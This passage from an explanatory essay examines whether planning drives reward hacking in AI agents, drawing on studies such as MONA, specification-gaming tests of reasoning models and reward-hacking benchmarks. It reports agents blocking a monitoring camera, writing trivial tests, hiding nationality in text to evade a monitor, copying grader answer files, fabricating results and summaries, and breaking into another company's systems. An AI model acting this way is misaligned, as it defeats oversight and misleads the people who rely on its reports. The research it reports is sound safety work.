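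They then edited the routes in levels they had built with a short way and a long way to the same result, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for a first step along the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in up to 98.8% of cases when the edit concerned its own path, and in up to 80.6% when it concerned the path of a box. With random patterns of similar size at the same layer, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

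The edits are strong evidence that these internal routes guide the agent's behaviour. The evidence that the agent also evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mainly examples in which the agent seems to start on one route, find that it won't work and switch to another. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

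Planning helps a lot in Sokoban and in many of the tasks people want agents to do. If a designer removes the planner and then trains the agent on tasks that are hard without planning, the agent may learn to plan anyway, this time without a separate evaluator that anyone can read or replace.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Language models write one token at a time, and for years it was unclear whether they plan words ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found that the model represented the rhyming word before it wrote the second line. When they changed that representation, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the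 words leading up to it.

The earlier words matter in this result because a probe can predict a model's later output even when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, whose future output is easy to predict although counting takes no planning. They therefore count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write both that word and a context that fits it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a probe can find from places in the network that causally affect the output.

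Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of the open model Qwen-3 on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the profession. Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. When the researchers switched off the internal features that stood for "accountant", models that had been right did worse on the "an" sentences. When they made those features five times as strong, models that had been wrong did much better. Neither change much affected sentences that needed "a", which models could usually get right by default.

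Planning over longer distances was much weaker. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half of their couplets, but they seldom built the line toward its last word as Claude had. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reported that signs of planning in two other language models faded quickly with distance. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the planning horizon was short for text generated from a grammar and longer for finding a path, where an early wrong turn matters.

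A network that prepares a rhyme or follows two lines of a chess game considers far fewer options than a search over a million candidate plans, so replacing a wide search with a trained network probably reduces exploitation of scoring errors. But the agent may still plan, and the Qwen results suggest that larger models plan more.

### Planning in writing

A language model can also plan by writing. Current reasoning models produce a long working text before they answer, and an agent can use that text to list possible actions, predict the result of each and choose one. The agent then carries out every step of internal planning without a planning module.

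Developers can make this more systematic. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes methods ranging from a single chain of reasoning, to trees in which a model explores several continuations, to graphs in which it merges and refines ideas from different branches. The methods that use the most compute are tree searches much like Leela's, with text in place of chess moves. Scoring errors matter more as such a system writes and scores more branches.

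The obvious way to remove written planning is to train the model to answer without writing anything first, but the developer then needs a way to measure whether it does. Many developers want *hybrid* models, which think at length about hard questions and answer easy ones directly, and they use reinforcement learning to teach the difference. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* that a model may continue thinking while the training procedure classifies it as not thinking, for instance if it puts its working into the part of the output reserved for the answer. Training then rewards the model for brevity even though it still wrote out its working.

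This is proxy exploitation of the measure that was supposed to show that the planning had gone. Gan and colleagues propose a training method that kept the probability of such behaviour below 10% on every dataset they tested. That may be low enough for their aim of saving computing time, but it would be less reassuring to a designer who relied on the absence of planning for safety.

### Training that ignores later rewards

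A designer who can't be sure of removing the planner can still remove one reason for it to plan exploits. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. If r₀ is the reward for the current step and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after it, training favours the action with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is the discount factor. An action that earns nothing now but corrupts the scoring of every later step can do very well under this formula.

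*MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the later terms with an overseer's judgement. Training favours the action with the highest r₀ + A, where A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens after the action. The agent can still learn actions that help in the long run, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

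In the simplest of the three MONA experiments, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. There are two boxes, but the designers want only one in the hole, so a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can then push both into the hole. An agent that takes 10 steps to push in one box earns 0.90, while one that takes 25 steps to block the camera and push in both earns 1.75. An agent that gets credit for distant rewards therefore learns to block the camera. Under MONA, the step that blocks the camera earns −0.01 and no approval, so the agent doesn't learn it.

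In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers rewarded it for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and programs that passed them but failed a better set of tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.

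In the third experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one.

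These comparisons are unusually clean because the two kinds of training in both language-model experiments used the same rewards and differed only in whether credit passed from later steps to earlier ones. They were also small, with two steps in each language-model task. In the programming task, the researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. In the loan task, the monitor was supposed to give the model a reason to hide nationality, but the model also hid it when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward. The experiment therefore shows that training across steps can produce a hidden code, but not that the monitor caused it.

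MONA limits what training rewards but doesn't forbid planning. Farquhar and colleagues say that a model trained this way may still act over long periods, and that it could pursue an exploit for reasons that come from other parts of its training. They prove that the training objective gives such an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The objective does give it an incentive to control the current reward and the overseer's approval. One-step exploits also remain possible. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that just returned the expected answer to each test.

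In the hospital, MONA would help against a scheme in which the agent first changes what counts as registration, for no immediate gain, and then benefits from low recorded waits for months. It would not help if the manager approved the first step because "a later stage of the intake process" sounded sensible to her. It also would not help if the recorded wait fell as soon as the agent changed the setting, because the whole exploit would then fit into one step.

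The source of the approval matters too. In a version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The model being trained again learned to hide the nationality, this time for the frozen copy to use. Farquhar and colleagues expect something similar if an overseer relies on a separate predictor, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that it would come from something the overseer didn't want. The overseer would then approve the exploit based on an accurate forecast.

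This approach limits what an agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players thought was a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits they thought developers could still detect and correct.

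### Whether models that reason more exploit more

If planning were the main source of exploits, models that reason at length should exploit flawed scores more often than models that don't. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner tested this in eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). In one, a model has to complete several short tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. The user will run a program that checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read this program and then invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

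The researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model exploited its task more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger gap between two DeepSeek models that share a design and the same initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, took improper shortcuts at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning. These rates probably come from small counts. If every task in the multi-task chains is counted, each model had 180 tasks, and the rates would correspond to 1 and 25 exploits.

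Both studies compare models trained in different ways, and the training changed more than their reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning were also more capable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some of the earlier models didn't get far enough in the harder tasks to be able to cheat. Reinforcement learning may also have rewarded similar exploits directly, especially in coding, where the increase was largest. A model could carry such a habit into new tasks without planning anything, much as the boat would keep turning left. The researchers had no access to the training runs of the leading commercial models and couldn't separate these explanations. Thaman likewise warns that the two DeepSeek models differ in their entire post-training.

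Thaman also cites a 2025 study by Palisade Research, which reported that reasoning models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, used exploits while playing chess. The study covers only chess, and models with different training differ in much more than whether they reason.

Varying how much a single model reasons is more informative. More reasoning could reduce exploits if they are hasty habits, since the model has a chance to reconsider, or increase them if they are deliberate, since it should help the model find them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at low and high reasoning levels. All six exploited their tasks more often at the high level, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to fewer exploits.

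Two Claude models could also run without reasoning, and they exploited their tasks at least as often that way as with any amount of reasoning. This is the closest these experiments came to switching off an agent's written planning. The evidence comes from only two models, both now fairly old, and they may still have planned a little inside the network. But it fits poorly with the idea that exploits come mainly from deliberate search.

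Even the setting for reasoning effort is a blunt instrument, as studies of other subjects show:

- It may change how many actions an agent takes. According to *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), higher effort led to longer reasoning over about the same number of turns on one benchmark, but to more turns on a set of software repairs. If each action had a 1% chance of turning up a loophole, an agent that took 40 actions would find one 33% of the time, and an agent that took 20 would find one 18% of the time.
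- It may change nothing. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 limits of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens of thinking per request. The model typically used about 400 per turn under either limit, and the sessions were indistinguishable.
- It may change how good the model is at the task. In *Sanzaru* (2026), where teams of agents have to deal with a simulated bomb, one model succeeded 20% of the time without thinking, 31% with limited thinking and 60% with unlimited thinking. A model that improves this much at honest work may also get better at exploits that take skill.

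Many exploits take little skill or planning. In one of Thaman's tasks, a model had to search a large log file for certain entries, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied the answers, all in two steps. When Thaman removed access to that file, the same agent did the task properly. Changes of this kind reduced exploits by 88% across the benchmark without lowering the success rate or affecting the agents' ability to plan.

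In 72% of the cases of reward hacking that Thaman recorded, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning, often as ordinary problem-solving. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up the results of a machine-learning task and said it was prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. This reasoning may not have caused the exploits. A model with a habit of taking shortcuts could produce the same explanation afterwards, or take the shortcut without explaining it.

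More recent agents still have this problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven leading agents on machine-learning tasks with deliberately planted, optional shortcuts. Judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, and prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. In another case, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Neither result comes from comparing agents with and without planning.

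None of these experiments gave an agent plans from a separate oracle. A direct test would keep the trained model, the flawed score and the number of actions the same, and vary only where the plans came from. The model could plan for itself, follow plans from a separate copy of itself, or act without a plan. If the exploits were about as common in all three arrangements, the training or the score would be a more likely cause than the planner. If they were common only when the model planned for itself, separating the planner would have a benefit that nobody has yet measured.
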